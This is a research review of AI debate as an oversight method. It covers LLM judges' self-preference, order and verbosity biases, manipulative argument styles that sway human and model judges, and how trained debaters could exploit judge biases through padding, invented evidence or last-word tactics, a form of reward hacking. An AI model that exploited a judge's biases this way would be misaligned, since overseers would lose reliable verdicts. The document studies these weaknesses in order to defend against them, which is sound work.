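Two debate speeches can match in length and tone but come from different models. A judge shows self-preference if it favours text from itself or its model family more than the text deserves. The judge isn't normally told which model wrote each speech, so any such preference has to come from the text itself.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

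Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found a correlation between models' ability to recognise their own news summaries and their preference for them, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). The correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference. A distinctive style could make a model's summary both easier for the model to recognise and more appealing to it.

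Familiar wording is another possible cause. A language model writes by choosing words it gives a high probability, so its own text is unusually predictable to it. If a judge rates predictable text as better written, it will favour its own answers even without recognising them. It may also favour answers from models trained on similar data.

Shared mistakes could have the same effect. Suppose two related models have both learned that every fourth year is a leap year, without exception. If one of them uses this rule to date an event to 29 February 1900, the other will not detect the error. Rewording the argument would hide its author's style but not remove the mistake.

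### Telling bias from a justified preference

A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. Some studies therefore look only at questions where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival answer is correct. Roytburg and colleagues argue that this method still overstates the bias, because a judge that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging other models' answers to it.

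One control for self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the correct rival answer. If the judge merely can't tell which answer is correct, it should vote for the two wrong answers about equally often. Any extra votes for its own wrong answer count as self-preference.

On QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set used in many debate experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30%. This is not evidence of self-preference, because it gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave other models'. The largest gaps were on other material, such as AlpacaEval, where Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points.

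Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

Some of the remaining 10% may not come from the judge's preference for its own text. The control compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers, but their mistakes can differ. On a multiple-choice question, the other model may have picked a different wrong option that the judge finds less plausible. Comparing only answers with the same wrong option would separate the judge's misconceptions from its preference for its own text.

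*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair presented in both orders.

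The first column of figures below shows how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders. For the baseline, Yang and colleagues used pairs written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
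| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores near zero. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a judge will overrate a debater from its own model family. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge might underrate a Claude debater.

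Order bias affects these scores. The baseline counts each pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Llama 3.2 3B's baseline of 0.7% means it was consistent on only about 1.4% of pairs. It chose almost entirely by position, so its score would be near zero whether or not it favored its own text. Kimi K2 Thinking's score is close to the lowest possible given its baseline.

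For the same reason, the baseline does not remove the effect of a general preference for some style, as Yang and colleagues intended it to. If LongCat favors long answers and also writes them, it will choose its own answers more often. The baseline will not rise to match, because each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with the longer answer as the target and once with the shorter. Some of LongCat's 31 points could therefore come from a preference for length.

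The quality scores are also imprecise. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the largest difference at which a pair counted as equal. Three human experts' groupings agreed with the classification on about 80% of deliberately hard cases, so many of the pairs, but not all, were probably close in quality.

A judge can also favour other models that are similar to it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models with a measure of how similar each model was to the judge. Every judge gave higher scores to the models more similar to it. Some leaderboards leave out the judge's own model to avoid self-preference, but this result suggests that this is not enough. In a debate between GPT and Claude models, a Gemini judge may be more similar to one debater than the other.

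### What cancels when a model debates itself

Khan and colleagues set self-preference aside in their main accuracy results because it cancels in self-play.

Shared mistakes do not cancel in the same way. If the debater with the wrong answer makes a subtle error, its opponent may miss it because both are the same model, and a judge from the same family may miss it too. The wrong side can then win even if the judge favours no author. Hiding the source text reduces this problem because many of the facts come from the story. However, all three models can still make the same faulty inference from a quotation.

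Assigning answers to the debaters gives some protection against the judge's existing bias. If the judge already favors a wrong answer, the debater assigned that answer benefits, and switching sides gives both debaters the same advantage. Open consultancy lacks this protection because the AI argues for its own answer. A judge from the same model family is more likely to favor the same wrong answer, and no opponent challenges it.

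A preference for the consultant's family can also exaggerate debate's lead over ordinary consultancy, as the log-odds model showed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Khan and colleagues gave the same GPT-4-Turbo transcripts to several judges, including models from other companies, and debate beat consultancy with each of them. Kenton and colleagues found the same when GPT-3.5 judged Gemini models on hidden-text tasks.

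*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes no such check. In all five of its pairings, the judge and the debaters come from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. When debate helped, it mainly made judges reject more wrong answers. A family preference could contribute to that pattern, because a judge might trust a single model from its own family too much until another model from that family disagreed. But a judge could also defer to any model arguing alone, whatever its family. Giving the same transcripts to a judge from a different family would help distinguish these explanations.

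### One tournament, three judges

Self-preference matters more in cross-play, where different models compete for ratings. GPT-4-Turbo judged Khan and colleagues' tournament of 20 debaters, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 later judged the same transcripts. Some rankings changed with the judge. For example, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth under GPT-4-Turbo, seventh under Claude 2.1 and eighth under GPT-3.5. The same three GPT-4-Turbo debaters took the top three places under all three judges. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built on the judge's own model.

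Their published win rates allow a closer check. The table averages them by type of match.

| Win rate of | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1 (six matches) | 52.7% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 against Claude models (six matches) | 33.4% | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4-Turbo (two matches) | 17.6% | 24.8% | 29.7% |
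| GPT-3.5 best-of-16 against plain GPT-3.5 (one match) | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

In the first row, Claude 2.1 scored GPT-4-Turbo higher than GPT-4-Turbo scored itself in five of the six matches, whereas self-preference should make GPT-4-Turbo its own most favourable judge.

The second row looks more like self-preference, since GPT-3.5 debaters did best with GPT-3.5 as judge. However, a weak judge distinguishes good arguments from bad ones less reliably, so the win rates it produces tend to be closer to 50%. The last row shows this effect, and self-preference can't be the cause there because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. GPT-4-Turbo comes from the same company as GPT-3.5, yet it was the harshest judge of GPT-3.5 debaters.

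A small preference for the judge's own model family could still be present. In one match, the GPT-3.5 judge gave GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 52.7% of the verdicts against plain Claude 2.1, while the GPT-4-Turbo judge gave it 42.3%. Unreliable judging alone would pull the win rate towards 50%, not past it. But the match had only 582 debates, so the difference between 52.7% and 50% could be due to chance.

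### Why Gemini judges may have underrated GPT-3.5

Kenton and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got lower Elo ratings with both Gemini judges than expected from its general capabilities. They speculated that the judges preferred their own model family. Gemma 7B, another Google model, also did relatively better as a debater when the judge was Gemini Pro 1.0 rather than Pro 1.5.

Their cross-play design cannot test the explanation. Four of the five debaters and both judges were Google models, so GPT-3.5 was the only non-Google model in every match it played. If its skill is s and the judges' preference for their own family is f, the ratings measure only s − f, so a weak debater with fair judges would get the same rating as a better debater with biased ones.

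Khan and colleagues' tournament gives some support to the simpler explanation, since GPT-3.5 debaters also did badly there with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. General capability may be a poor guide to how persuasive a model is in debate. Settling the matter would require a judge from outside both Google and OpenAI to evaluate Kenton and colleagues' cross-play transcripts.

### When the scoring model is also the judge

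A judge model can influence debates it did not write if it also selects the debaters' drafts. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo both to select drafts in best-of-N and as the main judge, so a speech written by Claude could be chosen to suit GPT-4-Turbo. Like self-preference in the usual sense, this can make results depend on the choice of judge.

When Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly as debaters became more skilled. They attributed this to differences between the two models' preferences and matched the scoring model to the judge.

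The comparison can't show how much matching the models mattered, because GPT-4-Base's strong position bias made it a poor scorer regardless. GPT-4-Base is also in the same family as GPT-4-Turbo, so the test did not compare related models with unrelated ones. Khan and colleagues add that they reused the debaters' earlier Elo ratings, although changing the scoring model may have changed the debaters' skill.

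The tournament gives better evidence, because the three judges read identical speeches. Best-of-16 helped GPT-3.5 most when GPT-4-Turbo judged (last row of the table). The gain was 1.23 on the log-odds scale with GPT-4-Turbo and 0.98 with Claude 2.1, so about four fifths carried over to a judge from another company. Only about half carried over to the GPT-3.5 judge, but that judge was also less able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the mismatch explains why Claude debaters with best-of-N ranked lower under the other two judges.

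Self-play does not remove this effect. Both debaters' speeches suit the judge's tastes, but the correct side may gain more or less from the selection than the wrong side. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to higher accuracy with all three judges, so the trend does not depend on matching the scorer to the judge, although the size of the gain might.

Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose among its own drafts, so when Gemini Pro 1.5 was both debater and judge, it also selected the arguments. Choosing the best of four drafts raised its Elo rating as a debater but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The rating may have risen partly because the chosen drafts suited this particular judge. Using a judge from another model family could test this.

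### Changing the judge's family

The easiest control is to choose a judge unrelated to either debater, but that judge may not be neutral if it resembles one side more than the other. A crossed design, in which judges from each debater's family and from a third family all read the same transcripts, is more informative.

Suppose X and Y are debaters from different families, and s is X's true advantage in log-odds. If a judge from X's family has self-preference f₁ and one from Y's family has f₂, the log-odds that X wins are

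- s + f₁ with the judge from X's family
- s − f₂ with the judge from Y's family.

Subtracting the second from the first gives f₁ + f₂, the two judges' combined self-preference. In Khan and colleagues' six matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, GPT-4-Turbo's average log-odds of winning were 0.11 with itself as judge and 0.21 with Claude 2.1 as judge. The combined self-preference is therefore about −0.10, or 18 Elo points against the judges' own models. The only match in which neither side used selected drafts or critiques gives almost the same figure, though one match is too few to rule out chance.

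This calculation assumes that both judges respond equally strongly to skill. If the judge from Y's family is weaker and responds to only half of X's advantage, the difference becomes s/2 + f₁ + f₂. A stronger X would then appear to benefit from self-preference even if neither judge were biased. Matches between debaters of the same family can show how strongly each judge responds to skill, as the GPT-3.5 match did. Using equally skilled debaters also avoids most of the problem.

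Even with equally responsive judges, the subtraction gives only the sum of the two biases. A neutral third judge would give s directly, and experimenters could then calculate each judge's own bias from it. Since no judge is known to be neutral, using several unrelated judges and checking whether they agree is safer than relying on one. The same applies to best-of-N, where the experimenter should also vary which model selects the drafts.

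### Changing the text or the way of judging

An experimenter can also disguise which model wrote an argument. Mahbub and Feng (2025), one of the studies that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to see whether this removed self-preference. In a debate, a separate model could rewrite both sides' prose at the same length and leave the quotations untouched, since the quotation checker requires exact matches.

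If the judge's preference disappears after rewriting, familiar wording or recognition probably caused it. If it remains, the cause may be shared mistakes or a real difference in quality. The rewriting model can also repair a weak argument or drop a necessary step, so the experimenter should check that the original and rewritten speeches make the same claims.

Yang and colleagues changed the judging instructions instead. Their judges picked a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average in the models with large biases. The method could be risky in a debate, because a debater with the wrong answer could win on relevance, depth and clarity, and so win the debate despite losing on accuracy and logic.

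Mixed panels are another option. If a GPT model debates a Claude model before a panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini judges, opposite self-preferences can offset each other. In the extreme case, the GPT and Claude judges always vote for their own side, so the Gemini judge decides every debate and the other two add cost without changing the result.

Panels also help little when their members make the same mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of whether a student's solution was correct, with a reference answer available. Across all possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges, majority voting added only 0.06% to accuracy, which was already near 89%.

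If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 96.6% of the time. The tiny gain implies that the judges usually failed on the same items, because of shared weaknesses or perhaps faulty reference answers. The five best judges in Laddha and colleagues' accuracy figures were all Phi-4 or Qwen 3 models, so every panel had at least two members from one family. Panels of less closely related judges might do better. Before using a panel, a debate experimenter can test the candidates on questions with known answers and count how often they are wrong on the same ones.

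## Human judges compared with model judges

Replacing a model judge with a person removes some of these biases but not all. Human judges seem to depend less on answer order than weak models do, and they are less prone to overconfidence, but the style of an argument can sway them too. Researchers have rarely tested people and models with the same procedure.

### Answer order

Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements on 47 questions in their main test. When people had a transcript to read, the order of the answers changed their accuracy only slightly. The accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judge of the time, changed about as little, while that of GPT-3.5 changed much more.

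Order mattered more in a separate test in which people saw only the question and the two answers. Their bias may have been no stronger, because the same bias changes more verdicts when the judge has less evidence. People were right about 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without a transcript. In the log-odds model, an order bias of b = 0.3 would make accuracy differ between the two orders by about 6 percentage points with a debate and 14 without a transcript.

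The human and model figures also come from different measurements. Because people remember what they have read, Khan and colleagues randomised the answer order and generated a new transcript for each person instead of swapping the answers in an existing one. Neither this method nor Kenton and colleagues' use of fresh debates can show how often a judge's verdict flips when the answers are swapped.

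### Confidence and deference

People were underconfident when they judged debates, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. The way Khan and colleagues measured confidence may partly explain this difference. People entered a percentage in steps of 5, up to a maximum of 95%, so anyone who was certain had to understate their confidence, while GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities had no such limit. The human judges had also spent one or two hours on a calibration game.

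Human judges' confidence was still a useful guide to their accuracy. In static debates, where the judge asks no questions, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of the debates and right in 94% of those. Adding up the confidence of several people who judged the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, while a majority vote over repeated GPT-4-Turbo verdicts added only about 4 points. However, each person had read a different debate on the question, so pooling their verdicts also evened out the debaters' mistakes.

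People who know an AI system's answer to a question can become too confident in it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people answered questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it.

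Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct. Most debate experiments avoid both problems by assigning the answers, so the judge doesn't know which one the debaters' model would have picked. In practice, a judge might know or guess. An experimenter could measure the effect by telling half the judges which answer the model gave on its own.

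### Two trials of argument length

Khan and colleagues tested length with human judges in two of their preparatory experiments. Experiment 5, with 32 questions and 578 judgements, compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Experiment 6, with 16 questions and 318 judgements, was the first to match the length of transcripts across debate and consultancy.

In Experiment 5, both debaters wrote short arguments or both wrote long ones, so it can show only whether people judge more accurately when both write more, and does not test verbosity bias. Human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments, so a very large effect of length is unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed. If the 578 judgements were evenly divided between the two lengths and the two protocols, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 percentage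 points between short and long debates.

In Experiment 6, people did better with debate than with consultancy even when both transcripts had the same word limit, so debate's advantage did not depend on giving them more to read. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the experiment used only 16 questions.

The judges' opinions suggest that they found length useful. Before Khan and colleagues imposed any word limits, 16 of the 21 judges filled in a questionnaire. Nine said longer arguments made debates easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations. Their mistakes are consistent with this, since in 67% of the debates that people misjudged, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations. But the researchers' list of causes for these mistakes had no category for length or order, so it could not have revealed verbosity or position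 bias.

Outside debate, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) directly compares how strongly people and models prefer longer answers. On average, the models' preference was 4.7 points stronger than people's. It was 11.3 points stronger for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 2 points weaker for Phi-4-mini. Llama 3.3 70B also favoured padding most in Soumik's test. These figures are relative to human preferences, so they do not measure how much of the human preference is itself a bias.

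### Whether the same debaters persuade people and models

Khan and colleagues found a sign that human and model judges respond to different things. Model judges had given Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 an Elo rating of 79 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 a rating of −60, a gap that implies Claude should win about 69% of their debates. But when people judged debates and consultancies by each model separately, the results for the two models were very similar.

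This evidence is indirect because human judges never saw the two models debate each other. In self-play, two debaters of unequal skill can produce the same judge accuracy. The trial also spread 519 judgements over two models and two protocols, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Human and model judges did agree that both debaters were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. Having people judge debates between Claude and GPT-3.5 would be a more direct test.

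Human and model judges partly agree when they rate single speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 opening speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated from 1 to 5. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another.

The strong models gave lower scores than people did and separated good speeches from bad ones more sharply. Qwen 2.5 72B and people both gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4 points, but Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. If debate judges behave the same way, a model judge's scores will show a wider gap in skill than a human panel's, even when both rank the debaters in the same order.

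Sternlicht and colleagues also had their five best model judges score new speeches by GPT-4.1. All five preferred these to the human experts' speeches. The researchers suggest that the tidy structure of GPT-4.1's speeches may have helped, since the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether people would share the preference.

### Detective debates with one side rewritten

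At Brown University, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether the style of an argument sways human judges. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent character, chosen because many readers had suspected them. Each side presented the facts, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story.

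For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulative style:

- *Verbosity* added a second supporting reason and explained it at length.
- *Anchoring* kept returning to one early fact and measured all later evidence against it.
- *Jargon* described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- *Fallacies* used faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.

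They applied each style to the side accusing the culprit and, in separate versions, to the side accusing the innocent suspect. With two variants of each, there were 68 debates. They recruited 400 people, excluded 31 who read too fast or failed a simple check on the story, and analysed the verdicts of the other 369. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

People chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side had the manipulative style, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's side had it. The average shift towards the side with the manipulative style was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002), which is half the difference between those two rates. On the log-odds scale, the shift was 0.37.

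| Manipulation | People | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own, but the groups were small. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points requires about 250 people per style. The study therefore supports an effect of the four styles taken together, but it does not show which of them work.

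Even the combined result is less certain than its interval suggests, because the analysis treats the 369 verdicts as independent although they concern only four stories. Four other stories might give a noticeably different average.

### Why the manipulation has to appear on both sides

If Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had manipulated only the false side, as Agarwal and Khanna did, they could not have distinguished a judge swayed by style from one that found the case hard. If they had manipulated only the true side, a judge swayed by style would have looked accurate.

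The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the style sways the judge, and the average accuracy measures how well the judge finds the truth.

The participants' answers imply that they were right in 51.4% of the ordinary debates and 51.5% of the manipulated ones. An experimenter who compared only these averages would have concluded that the manipulations had no effect, but they changed some verdicts from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong.

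The 8.6-point shift also depends on the judges' low accuracy. These judges had no verified quotations and did little better than guessing, so style had more room to influence their verdicts. If human judges were right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, the same pull of 0.37 would shift verdicts by only about 4 points.

In the ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time. That figure fell to 49.7% when the second speaker was given the style, but it also fell slightly when the first speaker was given it. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this could be chance. The comparison between the two manipulated versions is more reliable than the comparison of either one with the original.

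Most human judges did not notice the manipulation. About 55% reported some bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the ordinary ones. Only 30% identified the manipulated side. They chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate overall. The difference doesn't prove that noticing the style protected them, because they were asked about bias after giving their verdict and may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

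Even people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The confident judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right more often, but they had passed a selection test, practised for weeks and could see which quotations were real.

### Debates selected for their effect on models

Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened the manipulated debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues rewrote any debate that failed to sway at least one model, or that moved one in the wrong direction, until it passed.

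The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary wordiness or jargon may have less effect. But the filter resembles best-of-N, so the estimate may be more relevant to debaters that choose their arguments to win votes. The result also suggests that people and models share some weaknesses, since arguments selected for swaying models also swayed people. The size of the filter's contribution is unknown because the researchers didn't test unfiltered debates on people.

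The selection also prevents a fair comparison of human and model judges, because debates were included only if they swayed a model, whether or not they swayed a person. In the published verdicts, the six models chose the manipulated side 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people. The researchers had planned to compare people with models but dropped that analysis.

Differences between the models are more informative, because all six read the same debates. Each model initially opposed the manipulated side in 32 of the 64 cases. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 23 of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 4. A comparison between human and model judges therefore depends heavily on which model is used.

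### The first speaker's advantage

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards the first speaker. However, the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison is also between different stories.

The stories varied greatly in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. The last two stories had the same speaking order, yet their accuracy differed by 22 points. That gap is as large as the supposed order effect, so differences between the stories alone could explain the order effect.

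The models showed no preference for the first speaker on the four ordinary debates, which had not gone through the filter for manipulation. They chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. This could be a real difference between people and models, but four debates are too few to establish it. The experimenters would need to rerun each story with the other side speaking first.

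The fixed speaking order does not undermine the 8.6-point result. Each story had equal numbers of debates with the manipulation on each side, so neither speaking order nor story difficulty favoured the manipulated side overall.

### Using the design with model judges

Experiments with model judges could copy this design at much lower cost. A model can judge every version of a story, so the experimenter can compare its verdicts when the manipulation is on the true side and when it is on the false side. This comparison removes the differences between judges and between stories that added noise to the human results.

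An experiment with model judges could also correct some weaknesses of the original. It should keep every rewritten debate, or filter them with one group of models and test them on another. A test of verbosity should use padding that adds no new reasons. Each debate should appear in two versions, one with each side speaking first.

The opponent should also have a chance to respond. In the Brown University debates, the opponent never objected to the jargon or exposed the fallacy, so the result shows that style can sway people in a debate transcript, but not whether a debater who sees the manipulation can undo it. An experimenter could test this by producing each debate twice, once with the original rebuttal and once with a rebuttal written in reply to the manipulated speech. Having people judge a sample of both versions would show whether rebuttals protect human and model judges equally.

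## Training debaters against a biased judge

Most of the experiments so far used debaters that had not been trained to win. But the 2018 proposal was for a training method in which models debate many times and become more likely to repeat whatever won. With this training, debaters can learn to exploit a bias that changes a few verdicts in a one-off test.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several speeches for the same debate, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Random errors by the judge slow this down but favour different speeches each time, whereas a systematic error always favours the same feature. Suppose the judge has a verbosity bias of c = 1 in the log-odds model, and one speech is 10% longer than an equally good alternative. The longer speech wins 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A test with a few hundred debates would probably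 miss this difference, but training can reinforce it over many thousands. If speeches grow by 10% seven times, they end up almost twice as long and would beat the originals 66% of the time without making any better arguments.

Answer-order bias is harder to exploit, because a debater can't choose its place when the experimenter randomises the order. Fixed speaking turns are riskier, because a debater that always speaks last could learn to save its weakest claims for its final speech, when its opponent can no longer answer them.

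### When a bias cancels between trained debaters

If both debaters learn the same trick, its effects may cancel. Let d again be the pull of the evidence towards the correct answer. The trick raises the log-odds of a correct verdict by t when the debater defending the correct answer uses it, and lowers them by w when the opponent does. If both use it, the log-odds are d + t − w. The numbers below are invented.

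| What both debaters learn | d | t | w | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trick | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73.1% |
| A trick that helps both sides equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| A trick that helps the wrong side more | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50.0% |
| A trick that helps equally but replaces half the evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 62.2% |

Padding might help both sides about equally. Invented evidence probably helps the wrong side more, because the correct side can often find real evidence. The last row matters when speeches have a word limit, because words used for emphasis leave less room for evidence.

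*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes the agent score difference, which measures how much a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. A debater's overall win rate can't show this, because it rises whether the debater has learned to find better evidence or to write more forcefully.

### Self-play training in 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, was the first study to find that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater gave two speeches, and both sides wrote at the same time.

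The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. Before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Fine-tuning made it better calibrated and more accurate, but could also have given it the human readers' biases. About 10% of the human verdicts may have been wrong.

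The debaters first learned from existing debate speeches, then from their own. Whenever it was one debater's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score, C, was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer at the end of the debates containing the speech. Training then aimed for a model that preferred the first speech over the second with probability

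σ(7(C₁ − C₂)),

where σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. If one speech ends with 55% confidence and the other with 50%, the target is a 59% preference for the first. The formula gives the same target whether the extra 5 points came from a relevant quotation or from a more assertive tone.

After training, the debater beat the model it started from in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points on 433 held-out questions. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but the judge did not become clearly more accurate.

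Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The same two consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

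Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points. Ensembling accounts for 4 of these because it cancels the judge's pull towards whichever consultant is speaking (the term u in the log-odds model). Seeing both sides together accounts for another 3. Only the remaining 2 could come from the debaters' replies or their different training. An experimenter who compared debate only with single consultancy would therefore credit debate with gains that come mostly from hearing both sides.

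When each model gave only one speech, judge accuracy tended to rise with the consultant's skill as well as the debater's. The trend for consultants appeared in both single and ensembled consultancy but was not statistically significant. A rise in accuracy with debater skill is therefore weak evidence for debate unless the experimenter shows that accuracy does not also rise with skill when there is no opponent.

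### Did the debaters learn better arguments?

Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order in which the judge saw the debaters. In their tournament, each pair of models debated every question twice, switching answers the second time, and the model with the higher average confidence from the judge won. Neither step controls for length or tone.

The fully trained debater used 96% more quoted words than the version at the start of this training. Consultants used 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from the first. This suggests that debaters learned to provide evidence while consultants learned to do without it.

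The count would be more informative alongside the total number of words, because if the speeches had also become 96% longer, the share of quotation would be unchanged. Length could also inflate the measured gain in skill. The final model's win rate of 82.5% corresponds to log-odds of 1.55. If it wrote twice as many words as the original model and the judge had a verbosity bias of c = 1, length would account for 0.69 of that, and the final model would win only 70% of debates in which the speeches were equally long.

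Arnesen and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The debaters' win rates at different stages had a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges, compared with 0.51 for the consultants' win rates. So the debaters had learned things that also persuaded another judge, while much of what the consultants learned worked mainly on the judge they trained with. But both judges came from OpenAI, and a shared preference for longer or more forceful speeches would also produce a high correlation.

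### Debate training with a frozen, weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model and measured how the judge's verdicts changed. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

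The trained model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. In the baseline, a player called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In debate, a second player called Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticised the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her, and Bob's was the remaining share.

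This is a looser form of debate than the one in earlier sections. Alice chooses her own answer, and Bob doesn't defend an alternative. Bob is always rewarded when Alice's answer is rejected, so the roles are asymmetric, and nothing offsets the advantage of a trick that works only for critics.

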